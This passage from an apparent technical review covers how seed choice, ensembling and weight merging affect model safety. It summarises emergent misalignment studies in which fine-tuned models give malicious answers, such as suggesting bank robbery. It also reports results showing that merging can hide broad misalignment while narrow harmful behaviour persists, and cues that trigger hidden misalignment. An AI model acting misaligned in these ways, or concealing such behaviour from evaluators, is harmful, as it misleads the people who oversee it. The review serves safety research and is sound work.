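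*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examines judges that wrongly reject correct answers. When these errors follow a pattern, such as rejecting one kind of answer, the trained model learns to refuse to give answers of that kind even when it could get them right. If several judges share the error, combining them in a jury preserves it. The paper cites evidence suggesting that using models from different developers may not be enough, because their errors are becoming more alike.

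*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that if a reward model is close enough to the true reward, improvements measured by one carry over to the other. It also derives how fast an average of reward models from different training runs converges. But the average converges to the mean of the runs that a developer draws from, and if those runs all start from one pretrained model, that mean includes the pretrained model's errors.

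The members' scores cannot reveal an error that every member shares. Afrin and Shihab prove this by substitution. If every member overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if lists really were one point better and no member had made a mistake, so no statistic computed from the scores can distinguish the two cases. A developer needs outside evidence. One stronger judge is not enough, because random noise in its scores looks just like an error that the whole ensemble shares. Afrin and Shihab suggest two measures with unrelated errors, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge.

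*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) notes that developers have partly avoided the problem by moving to rewards that a program can verify. For tasks that still depend on preferences, such as counseling and creative writing, the paper uses a language model to read the policy's responses during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. The penalties allowed longer training before quality declined. Unlike a larger ensemble, they add information that the reward model did not have.

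### How much the pretraining seed fixes

Experiments with reward models showed that varying the pretraining seed helps more, but not how much of a model's behavior is determined before fine-tuning begins. Yang and Park measured this with their 278 small transformers, which differed only in pretraining seed. The pretraining text stated geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving their coordinates. The fine-tuning task was to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each training example, all four cities came from the Americas or all four came from the rest of the world, while the out-of-distribution test mixed the two groups. An answer within 10 degrees counted as right, so guessing scored 6%.

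Most of the models reached about 89% on familiar combinations. On mixed ones, 216 of the 278 scored no more than 20.5%, the study's cutoff for evidence of generalization, and only 15 reached 30%. Choosing the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss would have found only two of these 15.

The table gives scores for seven pretrained models, each fine-tuned with fourteen seeds that changed only the order of the data.

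| Pretrained model | Lowest of 14 seeds (%) | Median (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best group | 33.6 | 39.2 | 44.6 |
| Good | 31.5 | 34.2 | 35.5 |
| Boundary | 16.9 | 22.8 | 34.7 |
| Boundary | 13.9 | 23.1 | 30.8 |
| Boundary | 9.3 | 12.9 | 30.8 |
| Bad | 4.9 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| Bad | 6.6 | 8.4 | 9.8 |

The pretraining seed accounted for 90% of the variance in this grid, but that figure is inflated because the researchers picked the seven models to cover the whole range. In a random sample of 43 pretrained models with ten fine-tuning seeds each, the pretraining seed accounted for 74%.

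In the random sample, accuracy varied by about 3.6 points between pretrained models and 2.1 points between fine-tuning seeds, or about 4.2 points for a single run. Under the two variance formulas, the mean accuracy of ten fine-tuning runs would still vary by about 3.7 points if they all started from the same pretrained model, but by 1.3 points if each started from a different one.

These are averages of separate runs' scores. The study did not build ensembles, which can do better than their average member. For the two bad models, though, majority voting leaves little room for improvement. No seed got more than 9.8% of the questions right, so a majority of the fourteen could agree on the right answer for fewer than 20% of the questions. An ensemble that chose the most common answer, even without a majority, could exceed this limit, but only if the wrong answers were widely scattered.

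Further experiments traced the difference to how the pretrained models represent the cities. Supplying the true coordinates inside the network throughout pretraining and fine-tuning raised accuracy on mixed combinations from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates did not raise it. Training two bad models to imitate a strong model's internal representation raised their accuracy to about 28%, while training them to imitate its outputs left it at about 7%. In the language model Pythia-160M, copying the representation of a stronger pretraining run raised accuracy on questions that combine two facts from 22% to 40%. The models were small and the tasks mostly artificial, so the percentages may not carry over to large models.

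Averaging over more fine-tuning seeds therefore cannot supply what the pretrained model lacks. More seeds can help when a pretrained model is near a boundary, as in the three middle rows. The 100 BERT models' shared failure on passives may likewise come from something their common pretrained model lacked.

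## Rare bad modes under averaging

When only a few fine-tuning seeds produce a bad mode, averaging may remove it, depending on how common the mode is and how the developer combines the members.

### The odds for independent seeds

Suppose that each seed produces a bad model with probability p, independently of the others, and that a bad model gives the bad answer on every input where the mode matters. A vote among five members then gives the bad answer if three, four or five of them are bad:

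P(bad majority) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Chance that one seed is bad | At least one of five is bad | Majority of five is bad | Majority of eleven is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 83% | 16% | 8% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% | 75% |

If one seed in ten is bad, a majority vote among five cuts the risk of a bad output from 10% to under 1%. But if 60% of seeds are bad, voting raises the risk, just as averaging reinforces a proxy that most seeds follow.

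Seeds are independent only once the pretrained model and training data are fixed, and p can depend on both. Suppose 10% of fine-tuned models are bad overall, but they all come from one pretrained model in six, whose seeds are bad 60% of the time. A developer who picks a pretrained model at random and trains five seeds would get a bad majority vote about 11% of the time, slightly more often than with a single seed. Calculations that assume independent seeds may underestimate the risk of safety failures in particular, because *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that the prompts that defeat a model's safety training depend far more on its pretraining run than on the seed used afterwards.

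A rare mode is also hard to find. If each seed has probability p of landing in it, the chance that n seeds all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Seeing a 10% mode at least once with 95% probability takes 29 seeds, and seeing a 1% mode takes 299.

### One bad member in five

A vote discards a minority, but averaging probabilities or weights does not. In an invented example, an ensemble of five language models writes a reply one word at a time, and the first word starts either a harmful reply or a harmless one. One bad member gives the harmful opening a probability of 0.9, and the other four give it 0.001. The average probability is 0.18, so sampling from the average would begin a harmful reply 18% of the time. Averaging logits would give the harmful opening a probability of only 0.6%, because the four members that strongly favor the harmless opening outweigh the bad one. A system that always picks the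 most probable word would choose the harmless opening in both cases.

In a soup, every member contributes a share of its weight change. If one seed in ten is bad, 41% of five-member soups contain at least one bad member, usually with the bad weight change at a fifth of its full strength. The probabilities above don't measure how much bad behavior survives at that strength. The closest measurements come from experiments that merged models with emergent misalignment.

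### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by fine-tuning it on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a copy trained on incorrect car advice included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme in its list. Copies trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

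To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. The change in one feature separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. In pretraining text, this feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies.

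Their explanation is that the model learned to represent many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones. Narrow training on bad advice strengthens the malicious characters, because they make the bad advice more probable, and the model then also shows the rest of their behavior. If so, members trained separately could share a bad mode, because training would strengthen something already present in the pretrained model each time.

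Other work partly supports this. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice, which gave misaligned answers to 27%, 35% and 27% of prompts outside their training subjects. All three had shifted toward the same set of misaligned answers, but the medical model had written those answers, which may have increased the agreement. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards, which suggests that the starting model partly determines the outcome for every seed.

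But the mode is not always shared. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) extracted directions associated with misalignment from the internal activity of copies of the language model Olmo-3.1-32B. Removing a direction from the copy it came from reduced misalignment. But misalignment increased when a direction extracted from a copy trained on insecure code was removed from a copy trained on bad medical advice.

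### How much misalignment varies by seed

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* fine-tuned copies of twelve open models on insecure code, and other copies on secure code for comparison. Each copy then completed 240 sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", and another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how far the insecure copy scored below the secure one for the five models with a significant gap on at least one seed.

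| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Significant on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | seed 200 only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | seed 200 only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | seed 200 only |

Of the seven models not shown, six had no significant misalignment on either seed, and one had results for only one seed.

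The three inconsistent models' gaps differ in degree between the two seeds, so the models don't clearly have a good mode and a bad one. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, narrowly missed significance on seed 100 (p = 0.051). Timing may explain some of the difference, since misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the coding task. Qwen3-235B showed no significant misalignment up to step 24 of about 40 with one seed, but only up to step 12 with the other. A seed could therefore show no misalignment because training ended before the behavior developed.

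Testing two seeds also gives little evidence about a rare bad mode. If 10% of seeds produced a bad model, two seeds would both pass 81% of the time. Two passing results rule out, with 95% confidence, only bad-seed rates above 78% (since 0.22² ≈ 0.05).

The training data can matter more than the seed. When the same paper used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all twelve models scored as misaligned, partly because the medical data overlap with test questions about harm and safety.

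The number of seeds that count as bad also depends on the test. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the usual misalignment rates are sensitive to the small set of questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds. They tracked eight kinds of misaligned behavior separately, across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. Two seeds with equal scores may therefore not share a bad mode.

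### Merging misaligned adapters

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, measured how much emergent misalignment remains after weight averaging. They used publicly released LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one adapter per model fine-tuned on bad medical advice and another on risky financial advice. Training on this narrow harmful behavior also produces broad misalignment. In a related adapter trained on dangerous sports advice, 90% of the misaligned answers had nothing to do with sport, according to the post *model organisms for emergent misalignment*.

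A merged adapter is a weighted average of two weight changes:

ΔW(λ) = (1 − λ) ΔW_misaligned + λ ΔW_partner

In the main experiments, Zhou and Rodolà rescaled the partner's weight change to the same size as the misaligned adapter's, so that λ measured the strength of dilution. Another language model judged the answers to eight general questions, and the misalignment rate was the share of coherent answers it scored as misaligned.

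The result was expressed as a percentage of the weighted average of the two adapters' own rates when the partner was the other misaligned adapter, and as a percentage of the undiluted adapter's rate when the partner was a benign adapter trained on an unrelated task.

| Base model and partner | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
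| Qwen, benign partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama, benign partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

Merging two misaligned adapters with equal weight preserved 95% of the broad misalignment in Qwen and 92% in Llama, even though the adapters had learned from different data. Merging a misaligned adapter with a benign one preserved at most 1%. Averaging therefore removed nearly all of the bad mode only when one member lacked it.

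Misalignment fell much faster than the misaligned adapter's share of the mixture. At λ = 0.4 that adapter still supplies 60% of the mixture, but only 10% of the misalignment remained in Qwen and 5% in Llama. The rate of decline varied between adapters, however. When Zhou and Rodolà diluted Qwen's adapters with equal amounts of random weight changes, the medical adapter kept 38% of its broad misalignment and the financial one kept 87%.

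They also tested whether merging can create a capability that neither member has. They used activation oracles, which are adapters that read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. An oracle trained on two tasks together extracted a secret word from another model 23.7% of the time, though it had never been trained to do this. Oracles trained on only one of the tasks managed at most 9.5%, and no merge of them exceeded 12.6%. By analogy, if the intended rule is weak in every member, averaging is unlikely to make it strong.

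### Losing the warning sign

Merging with a benign partner also weakened the narrow harmful behavior, but more slowly than the general misalignment. To measure the narrow behavior, Zhou and Rodolà used a version of the eight general questions moved to the adapter's own subject, so that "How do I make a quick buck?" becomes a doctor's question. At λ = 0.4, Qwen's medical adapter kept 37% of its misalignment on medical questions and 10% on general ones.

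Across four adapters and seven mixing weights, the narrow behavior survived significantly better than the broad one in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the broad one never survived significantly better. Mixing with two other benign adapters, one for mathematics and one for information retrieval, gave the same pattern on Llama. Changing the score threshold for counting an answer as misaligned did not reverse any comparison.

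Merging can make broad misalignment hard to detect while harmful answers remain common in a narrower domain. Suppose an adapter gives misaligned answers to 30% of general questions and 60% of medical ones. With the figures above, the merged model would give them to about 3% and 22%. A test of 50 answers to general questions would find no misaligned answer about a fifth of the time, while more than one medical question in five would still get a harmful reply. Before merging, the developer would have seen the broad misalignment and known that something was wrong with the training data.

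Zhou and Rodolà attribute the difference to redundancy. When they kept random subsets of an adapter's weight changes, without a partner adapter, the narrow behavior survived better than the broad one in all 30 comparisons. The narrow behavior seems to be spread across the weights so that a subset can still produce some of it.

A simpler explanation may account for some of the gap. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026), the rate of unsafe answers in the training subject predicted the rate in other subjects along nearly the same line for five models and many training settings:

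Φ⁻¹(broad rate) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(narrow rate)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. With invented values of a = −1 and b = 0.8, a model with a narrow rate of 80% has a broad rate of 37%. If the narrow rate drops to 30%, the broad rate falls to 8%. The model keeps 38% of the narrow behavior but only 21% of the broad one, because the broad rate started lower and moved into the tail of the curve. Mukherjee and colleagues varied training settings and did not merge models, so the line may not hold when merging dilutes a behavior. If it does, any method that weakens what fine-tuning taught, including interpolation with the pretrained model, would make the broad behavior fade before the narrow one.

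#### Dilution in the training data

Diluting the harmful training data, instead of averaging weights, can also leave misalignment that standard questions miss. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, with at least three seeds per mixture. On the standard questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But with only 20% insecure code, misalignment rose to 22% and 31% when the prompt also asked for the answer inside a piece of Python code. This format resembled the training examples.

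The cue that triggers misaligned answers can be slight. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones were for fish. It gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Further training on good data has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues used 120 examples of secure code to nearly eliminate an insecure-code model's misalignment on their general questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained insecure-code models on up to 10,000 helpful conversations and could still bring out misalignment with prompts that resembled code. They did not test merged weights, but a developer who relies on merging to dilute misalignment should also test the merged model on prompts that resemble the members' training data.

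Internal measurements may give an earlier warning than a model's answers. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good training data, activation of the toxic persona feature rose substantially once 5% of the data was bad. Broad misalignment appeared in the answers only when 25% of the data was bad for health advice, and 75% for code.

### From adapters to seeds

Zhou and Rodolà merged adapters trained on different data, so applying the merging results to seed averaging is an inference. Models trained with different seeds in one setup differ from those adapters in two important ways.

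All the models are trained on the same examples, so every one has the narrow behavior, even if only some become broadly misaligned. Suppose a developer averages five models trained on subtly bad medical advice, one of which is broadly misaligned. All five contribute the bad medical advice, but only one contributes the broad misalignment, which the other four dilute. If the pattern in the adapters carries over, the averaged model would lose the broad misalignment and keep almost all of the bad medical advice. Averaging seeds would then hide the warning sign more thoroughly than merging with a benign adapter does.

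Seeds that appear clean may also have a weaker version of the bad mode, since they were trained on the same data, and the gaps in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* suggest that some do. Averaging them into a soup would then dilute the mode less than averaging in an unrelated adapter would.

The experiments cover only low-rank adapters on two base models, so full fine-tuning could behave differently. A language model scored the answers, though a second model and one human annotator agreed with it well. Zhou and Rodolà wrote the financial questions themselves and recommend treating the medical results as the main evidence. The numbers are also noisy. A separate sweep in the same paper, with fewer answers, gave 5% and 28% instead of 10% and 37%.

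### When dilution helps

Averaging can still help against a rare, unshared mode. The table estimates how much broad misalignment a five-member soup would keep, assuming that the adapter results apply to seeds, that bad members fully share one mode, and that good members are as benign as the unrelated adapters.

| Bad members | Share of the misaligned weights | Qwen | Llama | Probability if 10% of seeds are bad |
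|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 7.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 10% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 62% | 45% | 0.05% |

A vote becomes bad when three of the five members are bad, but with three bad members this soup would keep only a small part of the misalignment. If a mode affects 60% of seeds, the soup would have four or five bad members 34% of the time, while a vote would have a bad majority 68% of the time. The estimate is optimistic because clean seeds may carry some of the mode.

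Zhou and Rodolà found an even stronger effect when they merged at natural scale, without adjusting the size of the partner's weight change. One retrieval adapter, which strongly pushed the model toward aligned answers, removed both the broad and the narrow misalignment when it made up 10% of the mixture. The mathematics adapter left the usual gap between the two. A well-aligned partner can therefore remove the narrow misalignment as well as the broad misalignment that signals it, but a developer has to test the narrow behavior directly to know whether it is gone.

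Plain averaging kept more of both the narrow behavior and the broad misalignment than TIES, a merging method that trims small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts. At λ = 0.1, Qwen kept 85% of its broad misalignment with plain averaging and 48% with TIES. Because TIES also weakened the narrow behavior, it might weaken useful skills too.

### Testing the tail of an averaging procedure

An averaged model is a single draw from the procedure of training M seeds and combining them, so a developer who wants to know how often that procedure fails has to repeat all of it:

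1. Decide in advance what counts as bad, using both general questions and questions close to the training data.
2. Train M new members, combine them, and test the result.
3. Repeat with fresh seeds R times, without reusing members.
4. Count the bad results, and compare them with the same number of single runs.

If none of the R repetitions is bad, the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/R) with 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/R for large R. Halving this bound therefore takes about twice as many repetitions.

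| Failure rate to rule out | Repetitions needed, all clean | Training runs with five members each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 145 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,495 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 14,975 |

For a vote, testing single seeds takes much less compute. If 100 seeds are all clean, the chance of a bad seed is below about 3%, and by the first formula, the chance of a bad majority among five is below about one in 4,000. This assumes that the seeds are independent and that each one is plainly good or bad.

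The same shortcut does not work for soups, because the number of bad members does not determine how the soup behaves. The developer can build many soups from one pool of trained seeds, since averaging weights requires no further training. But soups that share members will resemble one another, and all of them will reflect anything unusual about the pool. Three hundred seeds give only 60 soups of five with no shared members.

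Which sources of variation to redraw depends on the question. A developer who will always use the same pretrained model and data can keep both fixed, but one who collects new data for each version should redraw the data too. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) measured these sources separately for agents trained by reinforcement learning. The seed explained at most 10% of the variation, and most of the rest came from the draw of training data and from unexplained differences between runs.

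In the hardest case in that paper, the runs fell into two groups. The trained behavior appeared about 9% of the time in 40% of the runs and about 80% of the time in the rest. Neither group was rare, but a statistical test on five seeds could not detect the split, and the second group became visible only with the tenth seed.

Error bars can also hide a rare bad mode. Researchers often compute them by resampling the test questions, which shows how the score might change with other questions but not with another training run. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore adds a separate term for variation between seeds, and where it has only one seed, it borrows the estimate from similar runs with several. This term widens the error bar around an average, but it cannot reveal a bad mode that none of the trained seeds produced.

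## Using disagreement instead of averaging it away

An average of several models answers every input, even when the models are evenly split. A developer who keeps the models separate can use their disagreement to identify inputs that may need more care. When models that fit the training data equally well answer an input differently, the training data did not determine the answer.

### Answering only when every member agrees

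When an input splits the members, the system can abstain, ask a person, or fall back on an action that the developer knows to be safe. The developer also has to decide how much agreement is enough. The strictest policy is unanimity, under which the system answers only when all the members give the same answer. It has a simple guarantee:

if at least one member is right about an input, any unanimous answer to that input is right.

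If one member of an ensemble follows the intended rule everywhere, every unanimous answer is correct, because it is also that member's answer. The developer doesn't need to know which member that is, and it doesn't matter how correlated the other members' errors are.

The drawback is that the system answers fewer inputs (lower coverage). The table gives the odds for a hypothetical input on which the proxy and the intended rule give different answers. It assumes five ensemble members, each trained from a different seed and independently following one rule or the other.

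| Chance that a seed follows the intended rule | Majority vote is wrong | Unanimous answer is wrong | No unanimous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 70% | 16% | 0.2% | 83% |
| 30% | 84% | 17% | 83% |
| 10% | 99% | 59% | 41% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Requiring unanimity produces fewer wrong answers than taking a vote in every row but the last, where no seed has learned the intended rule and the members never disagree. Adding members makes it more likely that at least one is right, but it lowers coverage on ordinary inputs because a single member's mistake can block an answer.

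All 100 BERT models were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 MNLI pairs, and all were wrong on 526. Answering only when all the models agreed would have left roughly 30% of the pairs unanswered. At most 7.5% of the answers given (526 of 7,052) would have been wrong, compared with about 16% for a single model.

Requiring unanimity would have given much less protection on HANS. Five seeds drawn at random would all wrongly answer "entailment" on at least about a third of the subject-object swaps (0.81⁵ ≈ 0.35) and on about 95% of the passives. Using the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models to rate a response is a similar precaution, and it also fails when every model makes the same error.

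### A vote with the option to abstain

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, replace unanimity with a statistical test:

1. Train n models with different seeds, and count their votes on the input.
2. Take the two labels with the most votes.
3. Calculate how likely a split at least this uneven would be if the two labels were equally common among all possible seeds.
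4. Return the leading label if that probability is at most a chosen threshold α, and otherwise abstain.

With ten models and α = 0.05, a nine-to-one split passes the test (probability 0.02), but an eight-to-two split does not (0.11). A vote among five models cannot pass, because even a unanimous one has a probability of 0.06.

Black and colleagues prove that, on any input, the ensemble has a probability of at most α of giving an answer other than the most common one across all possible seeds. On seven benchmark datasets, no two of their ten-model ensembles gave conflicting answers on any test point, and the ensembles abstained on 1% to 5% of points in most cases.

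This guarantee covers only consistency, and Black and colleagues note that the most common answer can be wrong. On the HANS passives, such a test would almost always return the wrong label without indicating any uncertainty.

Models can also agree on an answer for different reasons. On a credit-risk dataset, pairs of models with similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most influential input features. Agreement on one input is therefore weak evidence that ensemble members will agree on a different kind of input.

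### Disagreement as a detector

Disagreement is useful only if it appears on the inputs that cause trouble. Ensemble members are usually expected to disagree more on inputs far from the training data. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this with five ResNet-50 networks trained from different seeds. They used 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar images and nine other collections, including textures, medical images and random noise, as the unfamiliar ones.

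They measured disagreement with entropy, which is high when a prediction spreads its probability over many labels:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

The table compares how well this score and others distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Each figure is the false positive rate at a threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, averaged over the nine collections. Lower is better, and guessing would give 95%. The energy score is computed from the logits before softmax.

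| Score | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 62.1 |
| Disagreement among five networks | 78.8 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 58.0 |
| Average entropy of five networks | 57.5 |
| Energy of a single network | 47.7 |
| Average energy of five networks | 43.4 |

The ensemble detected unfamiliar images better than a single network, but disagreement alone did worse than one network's entropy, because members can disagree strongly only if each is confident. Two members that both split their probability evenly between two labels have a disagreement of zero, while two that put 99% on opposite labels have a disagreement of 0.92 out of a possible 1. The networks were individually unsure on most of the unfamiliar images, so they could not disagree much.

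Xia and Bouganis offer another explanation for the ensemble's advantage. Each network's uncertainty works as a detector, and because different networks make mistakes on different images, averaging cancels some of them.

Disagreement worked best on ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen because an earlier network was confidently wrong about them. That case is closer to networks that have learned different rules from different seeds, since each network can be confident in its answer. The other collections test something else, because their images belong to none of the 200 classes and so no rule could classify them correctly.

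*Trust Me, I Know the Way* tested confident disagreement more directly. Ensembles of three networks learned to sort the handwritten digits 1 to 9 into three groups. In some versions of the training data, either a color over the whole image or a single colored pixel revealed the group. The researchers then showed the ensembles images of the digit 0, which belongs to none of the groups, and examined the least confident fifth of the predictions.

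When the color cue was in at least 95% of the training images, the members usually gave conflicting answers with nearly full confidence. The single-pixel cue had a weaker effect, and when it was in every training image, the members drifted back toward agreement as training continued. Without any cue, disagreement varied widely from image to image. The disagreement a developer would see therefore depends on the cue and on when training stopped, even though the digit 0 was equally unfamiliar in every case.

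The test images were original digits without the color cue from training, so the members could not use the shortcut they had learned. Images whose color pointed to the wrong group would be a harder test, because members that all rely on color would probably agree on the wrong answer. According to the paper, members may not disagree if they all learn the same shortcut.

### Agents that ask for help

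An agent that acts over time needs the warning before it makes a mistake it can't undo. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, studied whether ensembles help agents avoid a danger they met in training. In their simpler test, an agent had to cross a five-by-five grid to reach a goal without stepping on a lava square. Agents that performed perfectly on the training grids still stepped on lava in new ones, even after training on 1,000 grids.

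Averaging the value estimates of nine agents with different seeds significantly reduced these catastrophes. In one example, an agent acting on the average would have avoided lava that a single member would have walked into. A separate classifier that blocked dangerous moves also helped, but with more than 100 training grids the agent solved fewer grids when using it, possibly because it was too cautious.

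The same approach did not work in CoinRun. Kenton and colleagues used a simplified version in which lava was the only hazard, and trained five agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels. Neither a majority vote nor an average of the agents' policies significantly reduced falls into lava. The researchers suspect timing explains the difference. In the grid, the fatal move comes one step before the catastrophe, whereas in CoinRun the agent lands in the lava several steps after it jumps and cannot change course in the air.

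They then used the ensemble as an alarm that could call a human. The alarm combined the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the five agents' estimates of how well the game was going:

U = aμ + bσ

For agents trained on 10 levels, including the standard deviation improved predictions of a catastrophe one step ahead. It helped less when the agents had trained on more levels or when predicting ten steps ahead, which would leave more time to act.

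In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let an agent ask for help with CoinRun's better-known failure, in which an agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end of the level runs past a coin placed elsewhere. The agent could hand control to an expert, a second agent trained with the coin in random places. They used the uncertainty of a single agent, not disagreement within an ensemble. Over 1,000 levels, they compared several signals for when to ask, with the agent asking equally often under each.

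Five of the signals came from the agent's probabilities over actions, such as the probability of its most likely action. The agent asked when the signal crossed a threshold set on the training levels. All five improved on never asking, but the agent asked mostly after reaching the right-hand wall and finding no coin, and rarely when it passed the coin.

A separate detector of unusual observations did better than the five action signals, especially when it used the agent's internal representation instead of the raw image. But asking the expert for help at random moments did about as well as the detector and significantly better than the action signals. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because many of them came early, while the expert could still steer the agent to the coin.

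Two controllers were trained on the test levels to decide when to ask, to see how much better a signal could be. The controller that received the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The one that received only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges.

This suggests that the agent never needed to look for a coin in training, so its representation did not contain the coin at all. If so, the members of an ensemble of such agents would probably not disagree about the coin, because Langosco and colleagues found the same behavior across seeds.

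### Training members to disagree

If models trained from different seeds give the same answers on inputs where the proxy and the intended rule differ, the developer can train them to disagree there. Diversification methods do this with unlabeled inputs, which must include some of this kind.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train one network with several output layers, called heads, which play the part of members. Their method, DivDis, minimizes the sum of three terms:

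- the ordinary loss of every head on the labeled data
- λ₁ × the mutual information between each pair of heads on the unlabeled inputs
- λ₂ × the difference between the mix of labels that each head predicts there and an expected mix

Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's, and it is zero when the answers are independent. Lee and colleagues chose to encourage independent answers rather than opposite ones because a head that always gives the opposite answer on the unlabeled inputs could still be using the same feature. The third term prevents a head from giving the same label to every unlabeled input.

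Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate models one after another. Their method, D-BAT, trains the first model normally. The second minimizes

loss on the training data + α × average of −log[p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0)] over the unlabeled inputs

where p₁(0) is the first model's probability for label 0, and so on. The quantity in brackets is the probability that two independent draws from the models' predictions would differ. If both models give label 1 a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.7. If the second gives it 0.1 instead, the penalty falls to 0.2.

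This kind of training also makes disagreement a better warning that an input is unfamiliar. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five classes of small photographs, used photographs from five other classes as the unlabeled inputs, and tested on a third collection. Ordinary ensembles gave many of the unfamiliar images a probability above 0.9, while D-BAT ensembles gave most of them a probability below 0.7. Accuracy on familiar images was 91.2% for the D-BAT ensembles and 92% for the ordinary ones.

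### Choosing the intended rule

Disagreement shows that at least two rules fit the training data, but not which one the developer intended. Swapping two of DivDis's heads leaves its objective unchanged, so the objective can't identify the right one. Averaging doesn't help, because two confident models with opposite answers average to about 50%. To choose between the rules, the developer needs information that the training data lacks.

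In the second stage of DivDis, the developer ranks the unlabeled inputs by how much the heads disagree, labels the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most of them right. Suppose that every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. One head may have learned to recognize the animal and another the background. Labeling one photograph of a cow in the desert is then enough to choose between them. Labeling another cow on grass would not help, because both heads would classify it correctly.

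Lee and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs. In the training set, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. The table shows accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, with two members in each case.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8 |
| Ordinary members, choosing the better one with labels | 36.0 |
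| DivDis heads, choosing the better one with labels | 82.4 |

Without disagreement training, the labels added only about a point, because neither ordinary member had learned to recognize the bird. Training the heads to disagree produced one that had, and the labels made it possible to identify that head. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default, but DivDis with four beat two methods that fine-tuned on 128, both on the waterbirds and on a dataset of faces.

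The advantage was smaller when the proxy was only partly correlated with the label. On the standard version of the faces task, DivDis reached 55.0% on the worst group, compared with 81.1% for another method, JTT. But JTT needed group labels to tune its settings, and it dropped to 40.6% without them.

The D-BAT results more directly separate choosing one model from combining models. The unlabeled inputs came from the test distribution, each ensemble had two members, and the best model was the one with the higher validation accuracy. Pagliardini and colleagues did not report ensemble results for the first three datasets, which are built so that a simple cue fully predicts the label in training but is useless in the test.

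| Dataset | Ordinary model (%) | Ordinary ensemble (%) | Average of D-BAT models (%) | Best D-BAT model (%) |
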